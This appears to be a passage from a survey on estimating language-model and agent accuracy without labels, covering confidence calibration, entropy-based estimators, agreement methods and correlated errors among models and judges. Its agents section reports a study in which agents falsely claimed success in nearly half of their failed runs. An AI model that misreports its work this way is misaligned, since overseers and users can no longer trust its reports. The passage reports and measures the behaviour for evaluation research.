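Training can improve confidence, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions from held-out topics, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

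They then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or only consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88, whether the favoured option is right or wrong. Yax and colleagues define the model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option, so accuracy is 0.97 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

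Confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data. For one model trained and tested on arithmetic, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics differed more from the training topics, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. If a shift makes such questions more common, average confidence will barely fall, so DoC will miss much of the drop in accuracy.

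Repeated answers can help when token probabilities become unreliable. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a way to learn confidence without labels, using whether a model's repeated answers to a question agree. When the language of the questions changed, the best version had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a version that predicted agreement from token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities on new kinds of mathematics questions, apparently because the relation between agreement and token probabilities differs between datasets.

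### Ranking answers and estimating a total

An estimator can predict accuracy without identifying which answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.95 to its right answers and 0.55 to its wrong ones. Only B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but A's average confidence equals its accuracy, while B's is 0.87, or 7 points too high. B also has the better Brier score, 0.06 compared with 0.16, so ranking models by Brier score doesn't show which model's average confidence is closest to its accuracy.

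In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) found the same separation in practice. They estimated the accuracy of nine open models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten benchmarks of mathematics and science questions with free-form answers.

1. At every token of an answer, compute the entropy of the 20 most probable next tokens.
2. Summarise the answer by a few statistics of these entropies, such as their average and maximum.
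3. On labelled benchmarks, train a small classifier to predict from these statistics whether an answer is right.
4. Run it on the answers to an unlabelled benchmark and average the predicted probabilities. This average is the estimated accuracy.

With labelled data from one easy and one very hard benchmark, the MAE on the other eight ranged from 3 points for the best-predicted model to 15 for the worst. With two benchmarks of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19 points. The classifier's ability to rank individual answers explained less than a tenth of the variation in these errors. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that the predictions for individual answers are noisy but right on average, so the noise cancels out over a whole benchmark.

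ATC needs only one statistic and did better overall. Over many choices of up to four labelled benchmarks, its median MAE was 8 points when the score was the highest entropy in the answer, compared with 13 for the classifier. When the score was the average log-probability of the tokens, a common measure of confidence, ATC's error was 17 points. Its accuracy depends heavily on the score, as it does for image classifiers. The study did not test DoC.

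The choice of source data mattered more than the design of the classifier. With one labelled benchmark, the median MAE was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, and with four it was 6 to 16. A classifier trained on mostly right answers, or mostly wrong ones, probably can't learn what distinguishes the two. For monitoring an LLM, it is therefore better to label questions that range from easy to hard than to label only typical ones. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature can shift the entropies without changing accuracy, so the classifier needs retraining whenever those settings change.

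Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tried the method on real conversations, where no answer key exists. They trained it on quality scores from another LLM and predicted the average score for each of 11 categories of request. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated well with the scores (0.79 to 0.91). For the other five, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and was not statistically significant. They could not explain the difference, and good results on the science questions did not guarantee good results on the conversations. Even where the predictions correlated well, the method predicts another LLM's scores, including that LLM's biases.

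### Which tasks can a model do without training?

Sometimes people need to decide whether to use an LLM for a task at all. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied this for tables of data, such as medical records or census answers. They turned each row into text and asked the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has diabetes. They used the probability it gave to "yes" as the person's risk score. They had 316 tasks, of which 31 were original and 285 were made by predicting other columns of the same tables.

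They measured success by AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank people. The results varied from worse than guessing to above 0.9. Of the signals they computed from unlabelled rows, the standard deviation of the risk scores tracked AUC best for all four models tested. On the 31 original tasks, its $R^2$ was 0.605 for GPT-4o, the strongest model, and 0.270 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that gives nearly everyone the same score isn't distinguishing between people, which was a common way to fail. For GPT-4o-mini, the average AUC was 0.72 over all tasks and 0.84 over those with a standard deviation of at least 0.4. (A model that gives half the people a risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.9 has a standard deviation of exactly 0.4.)

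Ren and colleagues also gave the models a description of each task and asked them to predict their own success, either as an AUC or as a rating. The smaller models' estimates were unrelated to their results. GPT-4o's were somewhat informative, but less so than the spread of its risk scores. One likely reason is that a description mainly identifies the subject, which explained little of the variation in performance. Only 19% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks on the same dataset. For example, a model could predict one column of a medical table well and another badly. The risk scores come from the specific task, so they can reflect such differences.

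A high AUC does not imply high accuracy. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, and a model gives each of them a risk of 0.9 and everyone else 0.6. Its AUC is 1, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it predicts that everyone will default, and its accuracy is 20%. Ren and colleagues found that scores were often consistently too high, as here, or too low. They recommend using the spread of the scores to screen out unpromising tasks, and testing on labelled data before any important use.

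### Agreement between fine-tuned models

The agreement method estimates accuracy from a line fitted to the agreement between pairs of networks. In 2024, Saxena and colleagues tested it on foundation models such as CLIP, GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, which they had fine-tuned, or briefly trained further for a specific task. The tasks included recognising objects, finding answers in a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

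Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so several fine-tuned copies of one foundation model may make nearly the same mistakes. Saxena and colleagues tried three ways to make the copies differ: starting the last layer from different random weights, changing the order of the training examples, and training on different random subsets. The agreement points usually formed a line in all three cases, but that line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the last layers started from different random weights. With the other two methods, the copies agreed too much on the target data, which made the accuracy estimates too high. The agreement check from the earlier experiments would not have revealed this, because the points still lay on a line.

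A collection could also combine copies of different language models, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The table gives the errors for collections that used random last layers and, for text, different foundation models as well. The errors are percentages of the true score, so an error of 10% on an accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points.

| Target data | Agreement (ALine-D) | ATC | AC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
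| Questions on Reddit posts | 3.6 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Questions on Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 24.4 | 34.9 | 7.3 |
| Questions on newspaper articles | 1.6 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 2.8 |
| Questions on new Wikipedia articles | 6.3 | 5.2 | 26.0 | 7.5 |
| Sentence pairs from a new collection | 2.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Product photographs (CLIP) | 14.6 | 84.2 | 63.1 | 75.4 |

DoC beat ATC on three of the four sets of reading questions, the reverse of the usual result for images. It was also much better than AC on these sets, so the models must have been similarly overconfident on source and target passages. But DoC was worse than AC on the sentence pairs, and all three confidence methods failed on the product photographs. Saxena and colleagues excluded datasets from this comparison if the agreement points did not form a clear line. ATC was usually much better than the agreement method on those datasets.

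These results don't cover the way most people use LLMs now. When Saxena and colleagues compared versions of one language model saved during its general training, without fine-tuning, the relation was weak and the method was unreliable. The language models were also small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Errors that several models share

Comparing LLMs from different companies would avoid the need for fine-tuning, but these models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

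Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and both are wrong on 15%. Then both are right on 75%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, they agree on another 5%, so their agreement rate is 80%, the same as their accuracy. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, their agreement rate is 84%, which overestimates their accuracy by 4 points.

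Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between models may therefore become weaker evidence of accuracy as models improve.

The same problem affects LLM judges, models that grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the judge had chosen it too. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underestimated that of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

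Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting events. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

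Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise concludes that a judge's raw estimate of accuracy is generally biased and that correcting it requires human labels.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared two predictors of whether a model would answer correctly: the model's own confidence over 20 repetitions and the average confidence of many models. On six benchmarks, the many-model average did better in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal. A model's confidence may therefore mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general. That would make it less useful for finding one model's particular mistakes, but it can still help compare whole datasets, which often differ in difficulty.

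### Agents

An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching files or running programs. A single confidence for the whole task is hard to define, because the agent can state a different one at every step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested a small open model on household tasks in a text-based simulation, where it succeeded about 20% of the time. Over all steps, its confidence seemed to predict success fairly well, but the number of steps taken so far can predict it as well or better, because failed attempts last longer. In one test without random sampling, the agent stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the start of every task, so DoC computed from these first statements would be zero for any two sets of tasks.

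An agent's final report is not a reliable label either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined nearly 12,000 agent runs with known outcomes. In two customer-service domains, the agents claimed success in 45 to 48% of the runs that failed. LLM judges detected these false claims poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.65, because they relied on confident closing language. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks, but it needed labelled runs for training. It also ranks individual runs instead of estimating the overall success rate.

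User satisfaction may not help predict whether an agent succeeded. *GAUGE* (2026) tested agents in conversations with simulated users. Of the conversations rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample.

Some agents do work for which even an expert could not label each decision. For example, a coding agent may change a program to make it faster, but the measured running times may vary too much to show whether it succeeded. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) replaces the labels with the statistical evidence from such experiments and calculates upper and lower limits on the quality of the agent's decisions. The paper uses this method to compare two Claude models that were trying to speed up a Python package. The limits hold however the agent behaves, but they require measurements of what its actions achieved,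 so the agent's confidence alone is not enough.
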